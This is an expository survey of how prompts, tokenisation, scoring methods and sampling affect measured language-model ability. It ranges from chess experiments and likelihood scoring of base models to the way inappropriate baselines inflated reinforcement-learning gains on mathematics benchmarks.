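A game record shows where the pieces are, but it also gives evidence of how well the players play, and a model trained to predict the next move should use that evidence. Carlini tested this with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. His header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. Despite these ratings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct replied by moving its own king out, one of the worst moves available. The move was still a good prediction, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often copy it, as happened once in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura.

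He next kept the position fixed and changed only the moves that led to it. He collected several thousand Lichess puzzles with their original games, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move. For each puzzle, he used a program called proofgame to construct a different game that reached the same position. These games were legal but absurd, with players giving away their queens. The model solved about half as many puzzles when given the absurd games.

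A chess engine would give the same answer in both cases, because the best move depends almost entirely on the position. Carlini offered two explanations. The model may have predicted a beginner's move because the earlier moves looked like beginners' play, or the strange sequence may have disrupted its record of where the pieces stood.

Karvonen's experiments help to decide between these because he could look inside his models. He trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to identify the piece on each square or classify the square as empty. The best probes for the larger model were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the same model with random parameters. Another probe classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, and was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random model. The training records contained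 only moves, so the model had learned to infer the players' strength from how they played.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Karvonen therefore edited the activations to see whether the moves changed. He picked a piece that the model was about to move and removed it from the model's internal board, leaving the game record unchanged. If the model uses that internal board, its next moves should be legal on a board without the piece. For the larger model, 92% of moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% without the edit.

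He changed the skill signal in a similar way. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model played Stockfish's lowest level. In half the tests, the game began with 20 random moves. The table gives the models' scores.

| Model | Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
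|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random moves cut the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. Lopsided positions alone can't explain this, because they should favour each side about equally often and pull the score towards 50%. Adding the skill signal recovered about half of the drop, though it hardly helped in normal games. The skill probe also classed 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as weak play. The model apparently played badly because the earlier moves looked like those of weak players.

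Carlini's result probably has the same cause, at least in part. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is far larger than Karvonen's model, and Karvonen's edit left about half of the loss unexplained, so the absurd games may also have disrupted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's tracking of the board. Chapman found a related pattern in gpt-3.5-turbo, which did markedly better at choosing moves in games between stronger players than between weaker ones.

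These results also complicate tests that use random positions to rule out memorisation. A model that plays poorly after random moves may be unable to handle unfamiliar positions, or it may be imitating the sort of player who would get into them.

### Spaces, castling and check marks

One extra character at the end of a prompt can hide a model's chess skill. Dynomight found that the open models played much worse when the prompt ended with a space, as in "1. e4 e5 2. ", than when it ended at the full stop. Cook (2025) discusses this result in *Practical consequences of tokenization details*.

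Tokenisers usually attach a space to the start of the word that follows it, so in training the token after "2." would normally begin with a space and the first letter of a move. If the prompt ends in a space, which a person would barely notice, that space becomes a separate token and the model has to continue with a move that has no space in front of it. Such sequences are rare in training.

Leaving out the space caused trouble for Carlini in one case. Kingside castling is written O-O, and queenside castling is written O-O-O. When a colleague castled kingside, the record ended in "30. O-O", and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued it with "-O", turning the colleague's move into queenside castling instead of making its own move. Carlini fixed this by adding a trailing space in this situation only, to mark the end of the move. Always adding the space would have weakened the model's play, but an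 automatic test that left it out every time would sometimes have recorded an illegal move.

Models that read one character at a time avoid these problems but can depend on other details of the notation. PGN puts a plus sign after any move that gives check, although a player who knows the position doesn't need it. According to Prince, a blogger, when researchers removed the plus signs from records given to an eight-layer model trained on about 16 million games, it made illegal moves almost 40% of the time in positions with a check. Every check in its training games had a plus sign, so the model had learned to rely on the sign instead of working out from the board whether its king was under attack.

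Tokenisation can also prevent a model from learning. Junkin and Nathanson first tried to train the open language models Llama and Pythia with their usual tokenisers, but neither model learned to play. The tokenisers merged neighbouring letters in FEN, so that a black pawn next to a black king, written "pk", became a single token. When Junkin and Nathanson gave every character its own token and wrote out each empty square separately, training succeeded. GPT-3 had a similar problem with long numbers.

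### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) revisited how much of a language model's chess is memory. They built three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side. For the unfamiliar ones, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, which often produced positions that no real game could reach.

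Chat models had to find the strongest move in each position, given in FEN. With reasoning at its lowest setting, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions, 8.2% of the less familiar ones and 51.6% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. GPT-5 improved greatly when it could reason at length, but in the unfamiliar positions it still lost the equivalent of three pawns per move on average, counting each illegal move as a loss of ten. It also used about five times as many tokens there as in the familiar positions.

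Pleiss and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on familiar patterns. They regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, because unfamiliar positions may be harder to play well, but the rules are the same in every position. Karvonen's findings strengthen this argument. If a model inferred that the players were beginners, it would choose worse moves, but those moves should still be legal, since beginners' game records contain only legal moves.

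However, Pleiss and colleagues presented the positions in only one format, which may account for some of the errors. GPT-3.5 gave illegal moves in 74.7% of all positions. Even if it failed in all 1,000 less familiar and unfamiliar positions, it must also have failed in at least 24% of the familiar ones. With Chapman's best prompt, which contained the moves of the game, gpt-3.5-turbo gave illegal moves about 5% of the time. The tests used different positions, but Pleiss and colleagues' familiar ones were mostly standard openings and should have been easier.

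Some of the illegal moves were also notation errors. In 14.4% of all positions, Claude's answer was not a correctly written move, and these answers made up nearly half of its illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they scored the moves in a second notation, which the models had also provided.

Training on chess alone can produce more general knowledge of the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a chess model with 270 million parameters and found that it consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training data, and good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. It did less well at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, where it was weaker than programs that search through possible moves. A model that learns by prediction can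 therefore handle some unfamiliar positions. General chat models may fail in them because they were trained on too little chess, or because of how the test presented the game.

High puzzle scores are weak evidence of general chess ability, as Tang showed with KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model trained only on pairs of positions and best moves, mostly from puzzles. KinGPT chose the right first move in 70.3% of puzzles on 20 themes, while a four-billion-parameter language model had scored 53.6% on a similar set. Tang had removed the test positions from the training data, so KinGPT was not simply reproducing memorized answers. But a version trained without the puzzles, on about 55,000 positions from Stockfish's games, found the best move only 2.2% of the time and made a legal move only 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the good scores largely to pattern-matching.

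He also raised the accuracy of RedPajama, an open base model, from 1.2% to 21.2% by having a program check each move and allowing up to ten attempts. The program also listed the other legal moves after each mistake, so the gain may reflect guessing rather than a hidden ability. If a position has 40 legal moves, ten different random guesses will include the best one 25% of the time.

Tang also tried a simpler change to the prompt, adding a line that stated how many moves away checkmate was, but its effects were less predictable. OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0%, while RedPajama's fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, even though both are base models with about three billion parameters and, according to Tang, were trained on the same text.

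## Scoring base models by the probability they assign to answers

In the chess and translation experiments, models wrote text and researchers had to decide whether it was a move or a translation. Likelihood scoring avoids this step. The evaluator supplies a set of possible answers and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them, much as Branwen did when he checked whether GPT-3 gave 0 or 1 the higher probability in his parity test. This method produces an answer to every question, so the attempt rate is effectively 100%, although the prompt still affects the probabilities.

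### From token probabilities to a chosen answer

The evaluator puts one candidate answer after the question and runs the model over the whole text. For each token of the answer, the model computes a probability given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the complete answer. In practice, evaluators add logarithms instead, because the products become extremely small:

ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

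Here x is the question and aⱼ is the answer's j-th token. The evaluator computes this total for every candidate and takes the candidate with the highest total as the model's answer.

Scoring answers by their total probability favours short ones, because each extra token nearly always lowers the total. It also favours common wording. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) argues that raw probability is a poor score because different ways of saying the same thing compete for probability. In *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) give the example of "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to write than "bathtub". If the options include "whirlpool bath" but not "bathtub", the correct answer may score lower than a wrong one in more common words.

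There is a correction for each problem. To correct for length, the evaluator divides ℓ(a) by the number of tokens or characters in the answer. To correct for common wording, the evaluator subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, for instance after the word "Answer:" alone:

ℓ(a) − log p(a | "Answer:")

This difference is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

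Suppose the question is "What helps soldiers see in the dark?" and there are three candidates. The numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Total | Characters | Total per character | After "Answer:" alone | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mirror | −6.0 | 8 | −0.75 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| a map | −6.5 | 5 | −1.30 | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| night vision goggles | −7.0 | 20 | −0.35 | −14.0 | +7.0 |

The answer "a mirror" has the highest uncorrected total. The goggles answer scores lower mainly because its first word, "night", is an unusual way to begin an answer. With either correction, the goggles answer scores highest. Its PMI of 7, using natural logarithms, means that the question made the phrase about 1,100 times more likely, while it made "a mirror" slightly less likely.

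The best correction depends on the test, and a correction can make results worse. Gu and colleagues compared them on 15 base models and ten tests. PMI gave the best score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, while dividing by the number of characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. For yes-or-no questions, they recommend no correction. If a model gave "no" a probability of 53% and "yes" 47%, dividing by the number of characters would change its answer to "yes" only because "yes" is one letter longer.

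### Answers in words and answers by letter

Evaluators can put the same multiple-choice question to a model in two formats. One example from Gu and colleagues is a question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of. In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but not the options, and the evaluator scores the words "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the four letters.

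People usually take exams in the lettered format, but it demands an extra skill from a model. The model must predict that the answer is iron and then map iron to the letter B, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) explains. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this skill symbol binding and tests it by checking whether a model keeps the same answer when the options are reordered. The paper suggests that training on computer code helps, because code is full of labels that stand for other things. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options can't affect a cloze score.

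Many base models assign the highest probability to the text of the correct answer on multiple-choice questions but can't give its letter. The table shows some of Gu and colleagues' results on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Random guessing scores about 25% on both.

| Base model | ARC-Easy, lettered | ARC-Easy, cloze | MMLU, lettered | MMLU, cloze |
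|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0% | 78.9% | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6% | 81.5% | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 97.7% | 89.6% | 79.8% | 60.7% |

An evaluator who used only the lettered format would conclude that Falcon-7B had learned no school science. Comparing the two OLMo models is more informative, because they are the same size and the second is a later version of the first. On ARC-Easy, the later model scored 57 points higher in the lettered format but less than three points higher in the cloze format, so most of the apparent progress in science was in answering by letter.

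Task location doesn't explain these failures well. Every prompt contained five solved examples in the same format, which should have made the task clear, and the scoring considered only the four letters, so the models couldn't fail by producing other text. Falcon-7B seems to have lacked the skill of symbol binding, which hid its knowledge of science.

Models can acquire this skill late in training. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU scores and found that its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. After that, the lettered score rose above the cloze score, which levelled off.

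For strong models, the cloze format hides ability. Llama3-70B scored 69.0% on the harder ARC-Challenge questions with cloze and 93.7% when it chose among lettered options. With cloze, the model can't see the options, so it can't compare them, and "none of the above" makes no sense as an answer without the others. But even Llama3-70B did no better with letters on HellaSwag, probably because choosing a passage's ending is close to ordinary text prediction. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared the formats across 22 models and eight benchmarks and also found that the better one depends on the task.

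It is often unclear which format a published score used. Gu and colleagues found two scores for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, both with 25 examples. A public leaderboard reported 60.2% using cloze, while Meta, the model's developer, reported 78.6% using letters. They recommend running both formats and reporting the higher score. This is reasonable for measuring what a model knows, though taking the higher score slightly favours models near chance.

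### How developers test base models now

Developers still use the cloze format for small models and early training. *IronLLM* (2026) describes two training runs from scratch in which cloze scores rose smoothly and showed a clear difference between the runs. Scores from the lettered format fluctuated near 25%, and the two runs' curves crossed repeatedly. *IronLLM* therefore uses cloze to monitor early training and the lettered format for final results. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses cloze for seven benchmarks because base models usually need solved examples before they answer with a letter.

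Other developers change the tests themselves. The suite in *Olmo 3* (2025) has 43 tasks, with an easier set for decisions made with little compute, such as those using models below one billion parameters. It also turns five short-answer tasks into multiple-choice questions. In *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025) invited researchers to design new science tests for models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, because existing tests often could not distinguish such models early in training.

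Counting right answers also discards information. If a model's probability for the correct answer climbs steadily from 5% to 30% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, its accuracy on that question is zero throughout. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead measures how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test. On 90% of the benchmarks, results from small models also better predicted which choices would work in larger ones.

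Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested many such choices together on 26 models with two billion parameters, each trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They judged a set-up by whether scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. Between set-ups that differed only in format, cloze won 76% of the time and letters 20%. For three larger models, with seven to nine billion parameters, cloze won 61% of the time and letters 38%. For the small models, scoring the probability of the correct answer beat the alternatives 93% of the time.

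They also tried a hybrid format, where the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores the full text of each option. This format did best on average for the larger models in Norwegian. It lets the model compare the options without having to match its answer to a letter.

These choices can decide which training data a developer buys or collects. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models with two set-ups, and the rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs of models were in opposite orders. One set-up used cloze and the other used letters, but they differed in several other ways, so the format may not be the main cause. The comparison also doesn't show which ranking was right. Qian and colleagues point out that a set-up can give steady, orderly scores while measuring something narrow.

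### Reading probabilities and asking questions

Evaluators can also use probabilities to test a model's knowledge of language. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares this method with asking the model directly. To test whether a model knows that plural subjects take plural verbs, an evaluator can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". Alternatively, the evaluator can quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that assigns "are" the higher probability could still answer the question incorrectly, because answering also requires it to report its own prediction.

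Hu and Levy tested four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judging whether a single sentence is grammatical, and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences. For each, they compared direct probabilities with three ways of asking the model. The direct method nearly always did best, with exceptions such as the two davinci models on the plausible-word task. Asking worked better when the prompt included both sentences than when the model judged each alone. The further a question was from plain word prediction, the less the model's answers agreed with the direct probabilities.

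Hu and Levy also scored the answers to the questions by probability, comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2", so rambling output doesn't explain why the questions failed. Because choosing between two numbered sentences is very similar to choosing between lettered options, weak symbol binding may account for part of the gap.

They conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. This supports a weaker version of Branwen's rule about failed prompts, but their evidence comes from only six models, most of them instruction-tuned, and from prompts with no solved examples. The closest to a base model was text-curie-001, which they describe as GPT-3 at its core.

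Later work has confirmed the result for small models but not for large ones. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found probabilities more reliable than answers to zero-shot questions in both base and instruction-tuned models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when scored by the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked.

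The two methods still agreed only weakly. Song and colleagues found a Cohen's κ of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. So a large model that answers grammar questions well may be using what it has learned about grammar as a subject, and is probably not consulting its own expectations about the sentence.

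Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether 17 instruction-tuned models could tell which word to stress. If somebody asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Direct probabilities beat chance in every model, and in the small models they beat asking which sentence was better. But in the larger Gemma 4 models, asking worked much better, with a best result of 95.3%.

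He attributes this to the models rarely writing capitals or bold type for stress unless the conversation already contains them. Both sentences are therefore unlikely, and the small difference between their probabilities is noisy. To test this, he instead marked the stressed word with random strings of symbols, which no model would normally write. Accuracy fell more when he compared probabilities directly than when he asked the model, and the number of cases where asking was clearly better rose from five to twelve. Because probabilities measure what a model would write, they are least reliable for text it would rarely write.

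*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) appears to contradict Hu and Levy more directly, but its result is more useful as an example of how scoring can go wrong than as evidence about which method is more accurate. It tested whether models infer from "The movie is good" that the movie is not excellent. Direct probabilities scored lower than questions in nearly all conditions, even in small models. However, the intended sentence always contained an extra word, "not", and Cho describes no correction for length. In the version with two numbered options, the intended one was always number 1, so a model that simply favoured "1" would have scored close to 100%. Hu and Levy had swapped the order to prevent this.

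### Predicting neuroscience results

Likelihood scoring also works on whole passages. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, such as "increases" in place of "decreases". The task is to pick the real abstract.

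The models never answered a question. Luo and colleagues ran each model over both versions and took the one with the lower perplexity as its choice. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

Perplexity is a text's total log-probability divided by its length, with the sign reversed and the result exponentiated. Lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict.

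The models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated their expertise highest for a given abstract were right 66.2% of the time. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered sentences, so they must have used the background and methods too. This also makes it unlikely that they were just detecting clumsy edits.

Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none. They also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test items. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, scored 63%, about as well as the experts, and one with 774 million scored 72%. A base model that cannot hold a conversation can therefore match or beat experts on this task.

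Models tuned for chat or instructions did worse than their base versions, and the difference was statistically significant across six pairs (p = 0.002). In a separate test of a smaller model, TinyLlama, the base version scored 70.5% and the chat version 65.5%. Luo and colleagues suspect that tuning for conversation hinders scientific inference. But they also used each model's instruction template "where appropriate", so the chat versions may have received the abstracts in a different format. Pasternak's explanation might also apply here, if tuning made journal prose less typical of what the models write. Without asking the chat models which abstract was real, we can't tell whether tuning removed the knowledge or only made their probabilities reflect it less clearly.

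A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), found that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A high score shows that a model has learned statistical patterns linking methods to results, but not that it reads a paper as a scientist would.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Picking the right abstract is easier than predicting an experiment's result unaided, because comparing the two versions reveals which finding is in question and leaves only two possibilities. Guessing alone gets half of the cases right. If test-takers either knew an answer or guessed, the models' score of 81.4% would mean they knew about 63% of the answers, and the experts' 63.4% would mean they knew about 27%. The models' lead is still large, but a scientist planning a study would need a model to propose the likely result itself. LAMBADA was harder in this respect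 because models had to supply the missing word.

Measuring the probability of a correct solution has a similar limitation, even with no wrong options to compare. The evaluator supplies the solution one token at a time, so the model predicts each step from correct earlier steps. When the model generates a solution, it has to continue from any mistakes it has made. Even if a model gave every token of a 100-token solution a probability of 97%, it would generate that exact solution only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). It might generate other correct solutions, but the score doesn't measure how often.

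The method also requires access to the probability of text that the model didn't write, which many companies don't provide. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they couldn't get token probabilities for them. OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for arbitrary text from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct two days before their paper was accepted. Song and colleagues tested only open models because most commercial ones don't expose these probabilities. Without them, evaluators can only ask a model questions and judge its replies.

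## Reasoning scores of base models with and without a chat template

When a base model has to write out the solution to a mathematics problem, its score again depends heavily on the prompt. This became a practical problem in 2025, when many research groups trained base models with reinforcement learning and reported how much their scores rose. The gain is measured from the base model's score before training, so a poorly suited prompt that lowers this score makes the training look more effective than it was.

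In this kind of training, a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the final answers. The training then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method to a base model without first tuning it on examples of good answers. Other groups tried to repeat this with smaller open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family.

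### Four prompts for the same questions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how six base models respond to questions before any reinforcement learning. They gave each model 500 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and measured the attempt rate directly by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text.

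The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question came inside the "R1 template", a short text that introduces a conversation in which an assistant thinks and then answers. With the bare question, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest attempt rate of any model, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that it is nearly a pure base model. The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, did best with the bare question, which they tried to answer every time.

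The researchers then scored two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics tests, always taking the most likely next token. They prompted the models with the R1 template, the bare question, four solved examples, or Qwen's own chat template, whose system message is an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. MATH500 is a set of 500 MATH problems.

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, five-test average | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, five-test average |
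|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| Question only | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

(The 7B model's average of 38.2% requires a score of about 20% on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 problems. The paper prints 0.2 there, which must be a slip.)

The 7B model solved 69% of the MATH500 problems when given just the question, but an evaluator who used only the R1 template would conclude that it could not do mathematics. Solved examples were also unreliable. They led to higher scores than the chat template on MATH500, but on AIME 2024 the 7B model scored 3.3% with them and 16.7% with the chat template.

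### Questions and answers in the training text

A bare question is normally a poor prompt for a base model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen2.5-Math models are different because their developers included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in the pretraining data. If each answer directly followed its question in that data, a bare question is a completion-style prompt for these models, and a chat template adds markers that the training documents did not have.

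*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on several families of base models, likewise attributes Qwen2.5's ability to follow instructions to synthetic data in pretraining. The Qwen2.5 models are still base models, but some of their pretraining text apparently resembled a chat.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Liu and colleagues tested part of it by further pretraining a three-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, including questions joined to their answers. Reinforcement learning then worked much better than on the original Llama. However, ordinary mathematical text also helped, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of mathematical pretraining than for the specific claim about layout.

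They also ran reinforcement learning on the 1.5B model with each template. With a suitable set of training questions, the average score reached about 40% whichever template they used. Going by the starting scores in the table, the gain was about 32 points with the R1 template, 16 with the chat template and 7 with the bare question. Most of the gain with the R1 template made up for the template having lowered the starting score.

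With the chat template, the best training set contained simple grade-school problems, and it nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Such problems can't have taught the model much competition mathematics, so they probably made it more reliable at using mathematics it had already learned.

### One paper's gains, recalculated

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's scores for its models before training with Qwen's official figures and with standardised tests of the same models. In most of the papers these scores were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when properly evaluated. The likely causes were unsuitable prompts, software that missed answers, poor temperature settings, tight limits on output length and a lack of solved examples.

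One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness, such as a coin flip, and the model's MATH500 score still rose sharply from 49.4%. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) had measured the same model without that training at 64.3%, averaging three runs and tuning the sampling settings for each model. The table shows how the gains, in percentage points, change if 64.3% replaces 49.4% as the starting score.

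| What earned a reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| A coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Random rewards gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards when measured against the original baseline, but less than half when measured against the higher one. Rewarding any boxed answer gave no gain over the higher baseline.

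This subtraction is only a rough correction, because the two baselines come from different test set-ups. The better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores, in which case the true gains would be larger than the last column suggests. In an appendix, Shao and colleagues report the untrained model's scores with five prompts, all in the same set-up. The last column below is the score divided by the share of answers that the scoring software could read, assuming unreadable answers scored zero.

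| Prompt | MATH500 score | Readable answers | Score on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' prompt | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The prompt from Hochlehnert and colleagues raised the score to 61.6%, so wording alone accounts for about 12 of the 15 points between the two baselines. Shao and colleagues also trained with each prompt, and the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts all led to similar final scores. A better prompt therefore raised the starting score much more than the final one, as the correction assumes.

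Hochlehnert and colleagues also used Qwen's chat markers, with longer instructions on how to finish the answer. Chat markers alone therefore don't explain a score as low as 49.4%.

The best of the five prompts was "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that typesetters use as filler. Shao and colleagues warn that other random passages don't always help. They had no good explanation for why this one did, and its lead may be partly luck.

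### What the model wrote when it failed

The last column of that table ranges from 63% to 82%. It would stay constant if prompts only changed whether the software could read an answer, so they must also have changed how well the model solved the problems, or which problems it finished.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. Rewarding the model for any answer that the software could read, right or wrong, raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 65.0%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 73.6%. Learning to finish in the expected format was therefore enough for about three-quarters of the gain.

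The untrained model rarely reached a correct answer without putting it in a box. When Wang and colleagues had another language model look for a correct answer anywhere in the output, it found one in 35.8% of cases, almost exactly the original score. The 1.5B model's outputs ended in repetition about 40% of the time, so many solutions probably never reached a usable answer.

Putting one example in the prompt of the larger 7B model raised its scores almost as much as training on that example did. Wang and colleagues trained the model on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail, whose supplied answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong (it should be 12.7). Its MATH500 score rose from 51.0% to 79.2%. They then put the same problem in the untrained model's prompt, along with a solution the model had generated, and it scored 75.4%. Across six tests, the untrained model averaged 22.4% without the example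 and 37.4% with it, while the trained model averaged 40.2%.

A single sail problem can't teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory, so this looks like task location. The choice of example mattered, since four examples from Qwen's official test software raised the 7B model only to 59.2%. The 1.5B model reached 59.0% with the sail problem in its prompt, compared with 72.8% after training on it, so prompting with an example did not always come close to the results of training on it.

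Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had a habit of writing Python code, which affected its score. It wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right and 28.0% of those without. After training with rewards unrelated to correctness, it used code in at least about 90% of answers. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 15 points.

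More frequent use of code can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising code use from 65% to 90% would have added only about eight points. Shao and colleagues also improved the score by rewarding outputs that avoided repetition, so several behaviors probably contributed.

### Raising scores by sampling differently

Like the prompt, the sampling method can hide a base model's ability. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they sampled tokens, without training the model or using a program to check answers.

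Their method favours solutions that the model considers likely as a whole. If p(x) is the probability of a complete solution x, they aim to draw solutions in proportion to

p(x)^α

with α = 4. A solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose, in an example adapted from Karan and Du, that a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has one possible continuation, and the complete text has a probability of 40%. Opening B has three possible continuations, and each complete text has a probability of 20%. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so it favours B. Karan and Du's target squares the probabilities of the complete texts before adding them up, which gives 0.16 for A and 3 ×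 0.2² = 0.12 for B. It favours A because A leads to the single most likely text.

Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible solution, so they approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when only relative probabilities are known:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
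3. The program keeps the new version with probability

   min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

   where q(new | old) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one. The two q terms correct for the fact that some versions come up as proposals more often than others.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the solution ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

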